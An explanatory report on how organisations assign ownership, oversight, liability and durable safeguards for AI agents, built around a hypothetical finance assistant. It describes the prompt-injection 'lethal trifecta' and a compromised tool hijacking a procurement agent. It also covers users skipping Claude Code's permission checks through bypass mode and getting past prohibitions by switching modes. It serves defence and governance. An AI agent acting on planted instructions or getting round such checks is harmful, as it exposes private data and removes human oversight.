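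Teams working on shared projects may already be reviewing changes less thoroughly. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which teams accepted proposed changes co-written with AI faster than those written by humans alone, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. This does not prove that reviewers were careless, because the AI-assisted changes may have been easier. Salerno and colleagues also cite research at Microsoft that associated adopting coding agents with a sustained rise in the number of changes developers completed. More changes with less discussion of each would be worrying wherever the changes affect security.

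Developers can decide how closely to review an agent's code based on how it will be used. One developer reads and approves every line of code that other systems depend on, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstration. A team can decide in advance which code needs close review and use software to keep prototypes away from live systems and customer data. Giving the agent smaller tasks also helps, because a reviewer can understand each change and a fix is less likely to disturb unrelated code.

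The team also controls how much work it starts. If it can carefully review four finished changes a day, it can delegate four, add reviewers, or decide which of the ten it will use without a careful reading.

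## Assigning ownership and legal responsibility

Even a team that delegates no more than it can review will miss some mistakes. Someone then has to explain what happened, fix the cause and pay for the damage. An organisation can assign the first two duties in advance, but who pays depends mostly on courts and contracts.

Many organisations have delegated work to AI agents before settling who owns it and who is legally responsible for it. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how their AI systems use data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

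### Who does what

Six parties have a part in the finance assistant's work:

- The business owner is the manager who approved the use, here the finance director.
- The security team sets the limits on what the assistant can reach and do.
- The overseer watches the assistant's work and can stop it.
- The user gives it a task, such as preparing this week's payments.
- The deployer is the company itself, which puts the assistant to work.
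- The developer trained the model on which the assistant runs.

Companies often make the security team answer for everything because nobody else has accepted the job. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells security software, told Help Net Security that this is a mistake. In his view, the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, and the head of security should own the guardrails, meaning what the agent can access, what it may do and how quickly someone can stop it. He has an interest in how companies see this job, but the division makes sense. A security team can judge whether a payment cap works, but it has little basis for judging whether faster invoice matching is worth the risk of a wrong payment.

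IMDA adds a product team, which builds the agent, tests it and monitors it after launch. In its account of an agent system that drafts internal reports at PwC Singapore, the business owner is accountable for appropriate use and proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on access and controls. The tool's developers also manage changes to the underlying model, so that users don't have to spot changes in its behaviour themselves. Users review and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

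The finance assistant's owners could divide the work like this:

| Matter | Who answers for it | Power that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the assistant should do this work at all | Finance director | To end the use, and to pay for oversight |
| Access, payment caps and the stop procedure | Head of security | To withdraw the assistant's credentials without asking finance |
| Testing, and changes to the model or software | Product manager | To delay or reverse an update |
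| Watching the weekly run | Accounts supervisor | To stop the assistant and hold its drafts |
| The instructions for a run, and approval of the auditor's email | Clerk | To refuse without being penalised for the delay |
| Releasing payments | A payments officer who did not request the drafts | To hold any payment and ask for proof of delivery |
| Faults in the model | Developer, as far as the contract provides | To correct the model |
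| Anything not listed | Finance director | To assign it to someone |

The clerk and the payments officer are different people because of an old accounting rule that nobody should both initiate and approve a consequential action. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list this separation of duties among the practices that organisations can extend from people to agents. A small firm may have to combine some of the other roles, but it should keep these two apart.

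A company can test such a table on failures it can imagine. Suppose the assistant sends the auditor raw invoice rows and the clerk approved the email. The mail system should have accepted only the file of totals, so the head of security answers for the missing limit. The clerk answers only for what the approval prompt showed. Now suppose the company pays a matched invoice for goods that never arrived. The assistant can draft that payment without breaking any rule. The payments officer has to explain why they released the payment, but if nobody had given them delivery records, the finance director has to explain why not.

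### Who may approve a new agent

Someone also has to approve each new agent before it starts work. One central group can approve all agents, teams can approve their own within set limits, or each team can decide for itself.

| | Central approval | Delegated approval within limits | Ownership by each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow when proposals outnumber reviewers | Fast for ordinary cases | Fastest |
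| Consistency | High | High if everyone reads the limits alike | Low |
| Knowledge of the work | Weak | Good for ordinary cases | Good |
| Typical blind spot | Local details, and changes after approval | Agents that someone has graded too low | Risks that arise between teams |

Suppose a company's teams propose 40 agents a month and a central board can review 10 properly. The backlog grows by 30 a month, and some staff will start using agents that nobody has approved. If four in five proposals fall within limits that teams can apply themselves, the board receives 8 a month and can keep up.

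The drug company MSD uses a version of delegated approval for its 75,000 employees, with stricter reviews for more autonomous agents. Agents at the middle levels of autonomy go through an existing impact assessment. According to IMDA, MSD will not enable the highest levels until software can enforce its policies while agents run. By default, it also restricts agents that come with purchased software to that software, because their makers may not have tested them across other systems. MSD's example shows that a large company can run such a scheme, but IMDA gives no approval times or incident rates that could show whether it prevents more harm than a central board would.

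The limits have to be simple enough for a busy team to apply. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) relays a warning that could serve as a basis for them, about the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who can plant instructions in the content can use an agent with all three to steal the data. A company could let teams approve agents that lack at least one of the three and whose actions are easy to undo. The finance assistant reads private records and suppliers' invoices, and it emails the auditor, so it has all three and would go to the central board.

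This rule has a gap when agents work together. The sales team might approve an agent that reads customers' emails and private records but cannot send anything out. The marketing team might approve another that sends newsletters but handles no private data. If the first agent can pass text to the second, the pair has all three properties, although each team followed the rule. Someone who can see what both teams have approved has to approve the connection.

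Approval can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint paper by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool it uses can then alter contracts and approve payments. Whoever approves an agent should therefore set an expiry date for the approval and require a new approval when the agent gains a tool or connection.

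### What official guidance asks for

Governments that published advice on agents in 2026 disagree most about which work an organisation should delegate to them. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this advice rules out the finance assistant, which handles suppliers' bank details and drafts payments. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. This suggestion is a fair challenge to the finance director, because ordinary software can match many invoices to orders without a language model.

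Singapore leaves more to the organisation. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework in January, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates its revision to 20 May. IMDA accepts that some risk always remains and asks each organisation to judge whether it can tolerate that risk. Under this approach, the company could keep the finance assistant if its leaders knowingly accepted the risk that remained with the permission table in place. The approaches differ partly because the six agencies write for government and critical infrastructure as well as industry, while Singapore writes for businesses that it wants to adopt agents.

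The documents also differ on how precisely to name an owner. IMDA would tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Reid and colleagues want a named owner who oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour, and someone accountable for its actions, the business process it carries out and its guardrails. Their version is stronger because naming a department doesn't identify who should respond to a problem out of hours, and a supervising agent cannot be held accountable. As Reid and colleagues point out, deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not work on agents.

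Naming an accountable person in advance helps most when nobody can find a single culprit. Reid and colleagues describe failures that emerge from many individually reasonable actions by several agents, with no decisive step for an investigation to find. They suggest attaching accountability to roles the organisation assigned beforehand, such as the system's owner or the person with authority to approve an action.

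Ownership is harder to assign when agents from different organisations interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no common authority. A company can move from the first kind to either of the others without noticing. For example, if the auditor starts using an agent to read the finance assistant's emails, the company can't inspect or stop that agent. The two firms then need to agree who corrects a wrong figure once both agents have acted on it.

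In the United States, NIST is still gathering views. In a concept paper, its cybersecurity centre asks how organisations should identify and authorise agents but sets no requirements, so a company that needs an ownership policy this year will have to write it without NIST's help. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would make it possible to trace an action to the agent that took it and then to the person who delegated the authority. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses and plans to discuss the next steps in November 2026.

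The developers' view comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It calls security a shared responsibility and divides it by what each party controls. Developers assess the general risks of their models and work on defences against prompt injection. Deployers restrict access, isolate agents, monitor them and, where appropriate, keep logs. Tool providers and outside parties, such as shops that agents visit, also have responsibilities. Users decide how to use an agent and how far to trust it, and the forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

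Dividing duties by control is a sound principle, but some parties can have very little control. The clerk who uses the finance assistant did not choose its permissions, and the company cannot retrain the model. If a developer's defences against prompt injection fail, the deployer bears the loss unless a contract or a court shifts it. IMDA therefore tells organisations to agree security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection with their suppliers in writing. If a supplier will not agree, or its agent does not log its tool calls, IMDA suggests restricting the agent's access to sensitive data or finding another solution.

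### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The guidance so far is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes some of the same ideas law, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 concerns design. A provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

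- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. A company that breaches these duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

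The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so the duties depend on what an agent does. An agent is high-risk if it ranks job applicants, assesses individuals' creditworthiness or decides whether they qualify for public benefits. Some systems that act as safety components in regulated products such as machinery are also high-risk. An exception for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks might cover an agent that only converts CVs to a standard format, but it never covers an agent that profiles people.

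The finance assistant falls outside these duties as long as it only matches invoices and drafts payments. If the company asked it to decide which self-employed customers may pay later, the assistant would be assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and the duties could apply. The company might also take on the provider's duties, because the Act treats an organisation that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose as its provider.

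None of this applies yet, because the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 requires most of what the research on oversight recommends, including a working stop control. Its weakest requirement is awareness of automation bias, because people who know about a danger can still stop paying attention to it, as the students in the app-permission experiment did. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could satisfy much of it with a clear screen, a stop button and a training course.

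### Does naming an overseer secure accountability?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her argument challenges an assumption behind many rules and company policies, that a decision is safer when a particular person answers for it.

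One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose state they did not understand. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on them. Elish argues that the design of the automation had shaped what the pilots knew and how much practice they had, but responsibility fell on the pilots as the last people at the controls.

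An approver of agent actions can easily end up in the same position. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A company that put a clerk in that situation and then dismissed them for approving the wrong email would be punishing one person for doing what most people do, and the next clerk would probably do the same.

Ben Green makes a related criticism of public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do tasks that, according to the research, people mostly cannot do. He argues that the policies therefore fail to help, and that they also do harm because having a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that prompts users click through may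 create an "illusion of oversight".

Green argues that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that its proposed form of oversight works. The public should be able to examine that justification. His proposal concerns government decisions, such as those in criminal justice and welfare. Public review would not apply to a private company's invoices, but the finance director could still ask for evidence that the clerk catches bad emails before counting the clerk as a safeguard.

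Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues set out what an overseer needs in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They give four conditions, which apply to the finance assistant's overseer as follows:

- Causal power means that the overseer can change what happens. The accounts supervisor needs a control that stops the assistant and holds its drafts, and enough time to use it before the evening bank run.
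- Epistemic access means that the overseer can find out what matters about the system and the situation. The supervisor needs the payment system's own list of drafts as well as the assistant's summary.
- Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Fatigue, boredom or a manager demanding speed can each undermine this.
- Fitting intentions mean that the overseer actually wants to do the job properly. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the number of invoices processed has a reason to let doubtful ones through.

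Assigning oversight to the accounts supervisor in a table does not give that person a way to stop the agent, or the information and time to oversee it. At most, it helps with the fourth condition by giving the supervisor a reason to care.

Defenders of named responsibility can argue that it matters a great deal because people take more care when they expect to justify their decisions. Some experimental support comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), in which students performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes erred. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than those who did not. However, the students had instruments they could check, so the result applies to overseers who already have the means to find a mistake.

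Named responsibility has a stronger effect on people who control the conditions. A finance director who must personally explain a wrong payment has a reason to buy better logs, hire a second reviewer or cancel the project. Under Britain's senior managers regime for financial firms, for example, the regulator can take action against a senior manager when the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Nandakumara told Help Net Security that this regime and Australia's financial regulator, APRA, expect a named person to be accountable for the results of AI. He thinks no organisation should put an agent into production unless it can name the agent's owner.

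Holding a senior person responsible can also cause problems. A nervous director might demand a signature for every action, which would protect the director but exhaust the clerks. Unlike most clerks, though, the director can fix a bad arrangement.

The argument for naming people is therefore convincing for business owners but much weaker for overseers. A company should name both and write down what it owes the overseer in return. Reid and colleagues propose one useful commitment, a maximum review load for each person, set by the level of risk. When the work exceeds this limit, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the finance director ignores the limit and a tired supervisor misses a forged invoice, the company's record shows that the director's decision led to the mistake.

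### Liability to people outside the organisation

An internal table of responsibilities does not bind a customer or supplier who suffers a loss. They will usually claim against the company that used the system, and the company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software.

The best-known case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could book at the full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

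Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

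The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement, whereas an agent can also act. But the reasoning extends fairly easily to actions, since a company that answers for what its software tells a customer would presumably also answer for what its software does to the customer's booking. In the United States, the model law on electronic transactions that nearly every state has adopted allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. California has gone further: since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

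Suppliers of AI systems may share the liability. Nandakumara's claim that "the vendor is never the answer" is good advice for a company planning its controls, but it overstates the law. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim against Workday to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

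Another dispute concerns whose permission an agent needs. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the customer and needs only their permission, while Amazon wanted some control over which software enters its site. A federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling in March 2026, and an appeals court then put the order on hold. A company whose agent uses other firms' websites should therefore read those sites' terms, because its employee's consent may not be enough.

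From 9 December 2026, a new European Union product liability directive will treat software as a product, so people can claim against the maker of a defective AI system for injury, damaged property or lost data. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used solely for business, so if the finance assistant pays the wrong supplier, the company has to rely on its contract.

The company may not recover much under that contract. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the company pays $500 a month for its assistant under similar terms, it could recover at most $6,000. The permission table lets the assistant draft up to $25,000 of payments a month, so one very bad month could leave $19,000 uncovered.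 The finance director can accept that risk, lower the monthly limit or look for insurance.

### Insurance against agents' mistakes

Ordinary business insurance may not cover losses caused by an AI agent. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude harm from generative AI. A company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an agent's mistaken payment or deletion.

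Hua and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, in which the agent's provider makes a precise promise, such as that its email assistant will write only to listed addresses, and deposits money with an automatic payment program on a blockchain. Software records the agent's tool calls and gives the user signed proof of them, so later changes to the record can be detected. A user who finds a breach files a claim with a small deposit, and an independent verifier checks the record against the promise. If the provider fails to produce a matching record within three days, the user wins the claim.

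Across three sets of test tasks, the system detected a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and sensitive actions as structured data, the detection rate rose to 79.8%. The system also wrongly reported breaches in 7.4% of runs that had none, up from 6.7%. About a fifth of real breaches would still go uncompensated, and a provider would sometimes pay for a breach that never happened.

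Despite its name, the scheme works more like a bond than insurance, because each provider pays claims from its own deposit instead of pooling risk with others. The provider also sets the payout in advance, so the payout may be far less than the loss, which is one of the faults Hua and colleagues find in present contracts. The scheme covers only promises that software can check, so it could compensate the company if the finance assistant emailed a stranger, but not if the assistant misunderstood which overdue invoices the clerk meant.

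## Introducing safeguards that staff do not switch off

A company can write good permissions for its agents and still lose the protection if staff switch an agent to a less restricted mode or connect their own. Staff mostly do this to get their work done, so a safeguard has to fit ordinary work as well as stop bad actions. A short trial rarely shows whether it does.

### Why a safeguard can pass a trial and fail in use

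The people in a trial are often volunteers with help at hand, and they use the safeguard for a few weeks on a few tasks. Suppose a new rule wrongly blocks one legitimate task in 200. A trial of 50 tasks has a 78% chance of missing the problem. If 500 employees then each give agents ten tasks a day, the rule will block about 25 legitimate tasks every day, and the people affected will start looking for a way round it.

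A trial also tends to measure one safeguard alone, while employees have to deal with all of them. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or did not follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort and benefit to themselves and what they thought the organisation would gain or lose. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people comply up to a point and then comply less. They call this limited willingness the compliance budget, and advise managers to use it where it matters most.

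The effort adds up across tasks, and according to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, perceived effort matters more than measured effort. Suppose a clerk will tolerate 15 minutes of security work a day, and passwords and encrypted files already take 12. An agent that adds 20 approval prompts of 16 seconds each takes about five more minutes. That might look acceptable in a trial of the agent alone, but it brings the daily total to about 17 minutes, which is more than the clerk will tolerate. A company cannot determine the limit in minutes from seventeen interviews, and the limit presumably varies from person to person.

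In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse argued that security staff often wrongly blame carelessness when employees work around a rule. They studied passwords through 139 questionnaires and 30 interviews, and found that half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. Many had several passwords and had to change them often, and one employee said a compulsory monthly change had forced him to write his down. If a company treats this as carelessness, it adds stricter rules, which take more effort and produce more workarounds. Another employee needed better information as well as an easier system, because he thought a stranger would be unlikely to guess his wife's maiden name.

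Employees who break a rule may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. Of these, 108 said they actively protected sensitive information. Yet 13 described people using colleagues' accounts because their own access took too long to arrive. One new team member borrowed logins while waiting about four months for access. Another employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, which was quicker than following the policy.

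Kirlappos and colleagues call these measures that staff devise themselves "shadow security". Managers accepted the measures because they too put productivity first, and the three managers in the study had received no security training. The interviewees had volunteered, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The study still shows why a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a safeguard works, since people who have found a way round it have little reason to complain.

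### How users of coding agents avoid prompts

Many Claude Code users avoid some of its approval prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had used bypass mode, which skips permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

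These figures show that avoiding prompts is common, but not how dangerous it is. The 62% includes people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command as well as people who never see a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, not people. If 3% of users always chose bypass mode and each ran ten times as many sessions as other users, they would account for nearly a quarter of all sessions.

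Anthropic also does not say how many of these sessions ran in a sandbox, where skipping prompts can be reasonable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands and credentials off limits. Anthropic does not report whether harm was more common in bypass sessions, which companies would most like to know. It published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly prompts were working.

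### Deploying first and setting limits later

Companies, like individual users, put off restrictions. Help Net Security reports that 62% of IT and security decision-makers agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, in the same survey that found 70% had given AI more freedom to act than a year earlier. When asked to name their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, the security company behind the survey, says organisations plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better but rarely do.

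Illumio sells software that contains attacks by limiting what systems can reach, so it benefits if companies worry that they lack such limits. Respondents could also name only two controls, and containment imposed from outside the agent, which also limits what it can reach, came near the top. The ranking therefore does not show that three quarters of the companies left their agents without limits.

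Other surveys have similar findings, but most also come from companies with something to sell. OneTrust, which sells governance software, asked a similar question. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports that 47% of OneTrust's respondents said their organisations encouraged the use of agents with defined controls, and another 40% said theirs encouraged it while the controls were still developing. This result is milder than Illumio's 62%, perhaps because "still developing" includes companies with most of their controls ready.

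The most independent figures come from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff. It sells training, but its poll of more than 3,400 people was not an advertisement for a security product. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents believed employees in their organisation were using AI. Only 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*. These figures support the claim that AI use has outpaced the rules. They cannot confirm Illumio's findings about agents, because they concern AI in general and a written policy is not the same as an enforced limit.

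### A rollout in seven steps

A company that wants its safeguards to last can introduce them gradually and watch for signs that staff are avoiding them. Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole, but each step addresses a failure that the research or surveys describe.

| Step | Usual failure | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agents already in use | Staff hide agents because they expect a ban | Access records show agents that nobody reported |
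| Give each agent an owner | The owner changes jobs and nobody takes over | Questions about the agent go unanswered |
| Start with a narrow task | The trial uses keen volunteers and easy cases | Nobody in the trial asks for a change |
| Set safe defaults centrally | The defaults block ordinary work | More sessions start in bypass mode |
| Provide a quick route to more access | Requests take so long that people borrow access | Agents act under a colleague's account |
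| Widen limits on evidence | The loudest team gets the widest limits | Nobody can say what evidence supported a change |
| Remove unused access | Permissions outlive the project | An agent's access still works after its last task |

Agents are hard to find. An agent that a sales manager builds inside a customer database runs on the database company's computers, so security software on the manager's laptop won't detect it. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes data from Nudge Security, which monitors AI tools for its customers. Among customers with at least one agent, the median customer had seven agents, and across all customers the agents ran on 15 platforms. A company should therefore check the administrator's page of every platform that offers agents, and the list of access permissions employees have granted by clicking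 "allow".

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% of enterprises had agents they had not known about, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Enterprises found them most often in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms (47%). Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the problem. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees use agents their employer has not approved, according to IDM's *Shadow AI Agents Pose Security Risk*. Microsoft also has an interest, because it sells a product for managing agents.

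Technical searches will miss some agents, so the company also has to ask its staff about them. Before the interviews that Kirlappos and colleagues analysed, the head of security promised that nobody would identify the participants or follow up on what they said. A company could offer similar protection, such as a month in which anyone can report an agent without being punished or automatically losing it.

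Nandakumara argues that companies can start restricting agents before they have a complete inventory. He would start with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would hurt the company most, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and block everything else. Microsoft recommends a central registry of agents. Both recommend roughly what they sell. The two proposals are compatible, because a company can restrict its most dangerous known agent this week and keep looking for the others.

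The paperwork for every transfer and resignation should include assigning the person's agents to a new owner. Nudge Security points out that an agent's access may stay the same when its creator changes roles. For example, if a clerk who built an invoice agent moves to marketing, the agent may go on reading supplier records with the clerk's old access.

At first, the finance assistant could match invoices from only 20 suppliers and draft no payments. Some of these suppliers should be ones who send scanned or incomplete invoices, and the trial should run through the end of a month, when the department is busiest. The trial should also include a clerk who never wanted an agent. If that clerk can do a normal day's work within the limits, other people probably can too.

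Central defaults matter because few people change settings that work for them. In Claude Code, an administrator can choose the starting mode for the whole organisation and add prohibitions that the automated reviewer enforces even if a user asks for the action. Auto mode also suspends personal rules broad enough to let an agent run any code. However, switching to another mode restores those rules and lets the user get past the prohibitions. The company therefore needs to control which modes people can switch to, as well as the mode they start in.

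A strict default lasts only if people can get more access quickly when they need it. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a Vanson Bourne survey in which 87% of 3,600 business decision-makers said AI projects needed faster authorisation. Of that group, 91% also wanted more effective approval and monitoring, so they were not simply asking for fewer controls. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to a personal AI app despite knowing the risk, and said "blocking access doesn't work".

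The company could promise an answer within an hour for narrow requests, such as access to one more folder for a day, and have that access expire automatically. It should measure how long people wait. A fall in requests may mean that the defaults suit everyone, or that staff have given up asking. To tell which, the company can check whether people are still doing the work that used to need extra access, and whose account they are using.

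A company should base any decision to widen a limit on evidence from the work the limit affects. Suppose the payment system rejects 30 of the finance assistant's drafts in a month because they exceed $5,000, and a clerk finds that 28 were legitimate bills from the same two suppliers. The company could raise the limit for those two suppliers and keep it at $5,000 for the rest. It should also check how often the assistant makes mistakes. Three hundred correct drafts in a row would rule out error rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. With a limit of $10,000 per payment, a 1% error rate could still cost up to $100 per draft on average, unless the person who releases payments catches the errors.

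Attackers can exploit access that nobody uses. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool made by Salesloft, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce databases. Such grants last until someone revokes them, often long after an employee has stopped using the tool. Only 21% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents. A company could suspend any permission that an agent has not used for 90 days, after asking the agent's owner whether it is needed for rare jobs such as the annual audit. A mistaken suspension does little harm if the owner can reverse it the same day.

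### What company cases can show

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with auto mode. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, approval fatigue had been pushing engineers towards bypass mode. After the switch, a Gusto engineer reported fewer repeated prompts and faster work. Gusto also sends the agent's requests to outside tools through a proxy that restricts and inspects them.

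Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026 and later made auto mode the default for everyone through central settings. Before that, its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, had found maintaining lists of approved commands tedious. He advises other companies to standardise how people work with agents and to monitor them. He says that letting everyone build their own workflows without monitoring "would be very dangerous".

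Anthropic chose these customers and published their accounts, so the accounts are likely to be success stories. With many thousands of customers to choose from, it could have found three satisfied companies even if most rollouts had gone badly. None of the accounts includes how many sessions ran in bypass mode before and after the change, or how many harmful actions got through.

Gusto's one measurement is weak evidence that the reviewer works. Its team found that about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one blocked action, which Anthropic takes as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But mistaken blocks could produce the same figure. If each session consisted of just 26 harmless actions, and the reviewer blocked them at random at the 0.4% rate Anthropic measured in March, about 10% of sessions would still include a block. Gusto would have to check a sample of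 its blocks to find out how many were right. One of its engineers says the blocks he saw made sense, which is encouraging but is only one person's experience.

The cases are more useful for showing what these engineers still refuse to leave to auto mode. Chad Kunsman of Gusto checks each tool call by hand when he works on production systems. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads every review Claude Code writes of a colleague's work before it goes out. These details do not make the product look better, so the selection of favourable cases is less likely to explain them.

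Zhou's earlier solution also shows how a company can learn from its staff. Engineers at Nuro hated approving prompts, but the company thought skipping them all was too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a prototype that sent each action to a small model, which approved the 90% of actions that were routine and referred anything sensitive to a person. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that security staff should treat such home-made solutions as a starting point for official ones. A company that finds a similar tool in its inventory could test it and offer everyone a safer version instead of banning it.

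### Who gains and who pays

Security rules often take one group's time to benefit another. If a new check takes each of 500 employees five minutes a day, it uses about 42 hours a day in total, worth $2,500 at $60 an hour. This time does not appear in the security team's budget, and Kirlappos and colleagues found that organisations do not track it. A security team that had to report the hours it imposed would have a reason to drop its least useful checks, which would leave more of staff's compliance budget for the others.

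Removing a check can shift the burden in the other direction. Anthropic says that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25% more sets of code changes. The companies and engineers who adopted it may have been more productive anyway, but if auto mode caused the whole increase, a team that used to review 40 sets of changes a week would receive 50. If its reviewers had no extra time, each set would get 20% less attention. The engineers who start the agents would benefit, while their reviewers would work longer or miss more mistakes. The company's own customers would also be harmed if a mistake exposed their data.

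This may be why Zhou and Magnussen still required a person's approval for anything that reaches other people. They dropped checks only where they would bear most of the consequences themselves. A company could use the same rule to decide which checks its staff may switch off.

Anthropic gains when customers run its agents for longer, which is another reason to treat its productivity figures with care. But it has removed one incentive to avoid the safeguard. The reviewer uses extra tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure use, and until August 2026 Claude Code users on individual and team plans paid for them. They could avoid this charge by using bypass mode, which was riskier.

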